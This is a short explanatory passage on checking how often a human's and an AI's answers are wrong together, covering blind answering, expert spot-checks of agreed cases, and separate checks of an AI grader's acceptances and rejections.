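A human and an AI are least likely to give the same wrong answer when neither has seen the other's answer, both are accurate, they find different cases difficult, and there are many possible wrong answers. An organisation can arrange in advance for them to answer without seeing each other's answers, but it needs ground truth for a sample of cases to find out how often their errors coincide.

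The sample that experts check has to include matches, the cases on which the human and the AI agree, although busy staff are most likely to skip these. If experts check 100 randomly chosen matches and find no errors, up to about 3% of all matches could still be wrong. Experts should also compare the accuracy of the matches with the human's accuracy alone, because if the two are the same, the AI's agreement adds no evidence that the human is right.

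Each answer needs to be checked separately. In the rare-disease example, a second blind "yes" was strong evidence of disease, but a second "no" would have added little, because nearly all the patients were healthy anyway. For an AI grader, developers should check how many of its acceptances people confirm, and do the same for its rejections. The results are a good guide only to similar cases, so developers should repeat the check when the model changes or starts grading a different kind of work.
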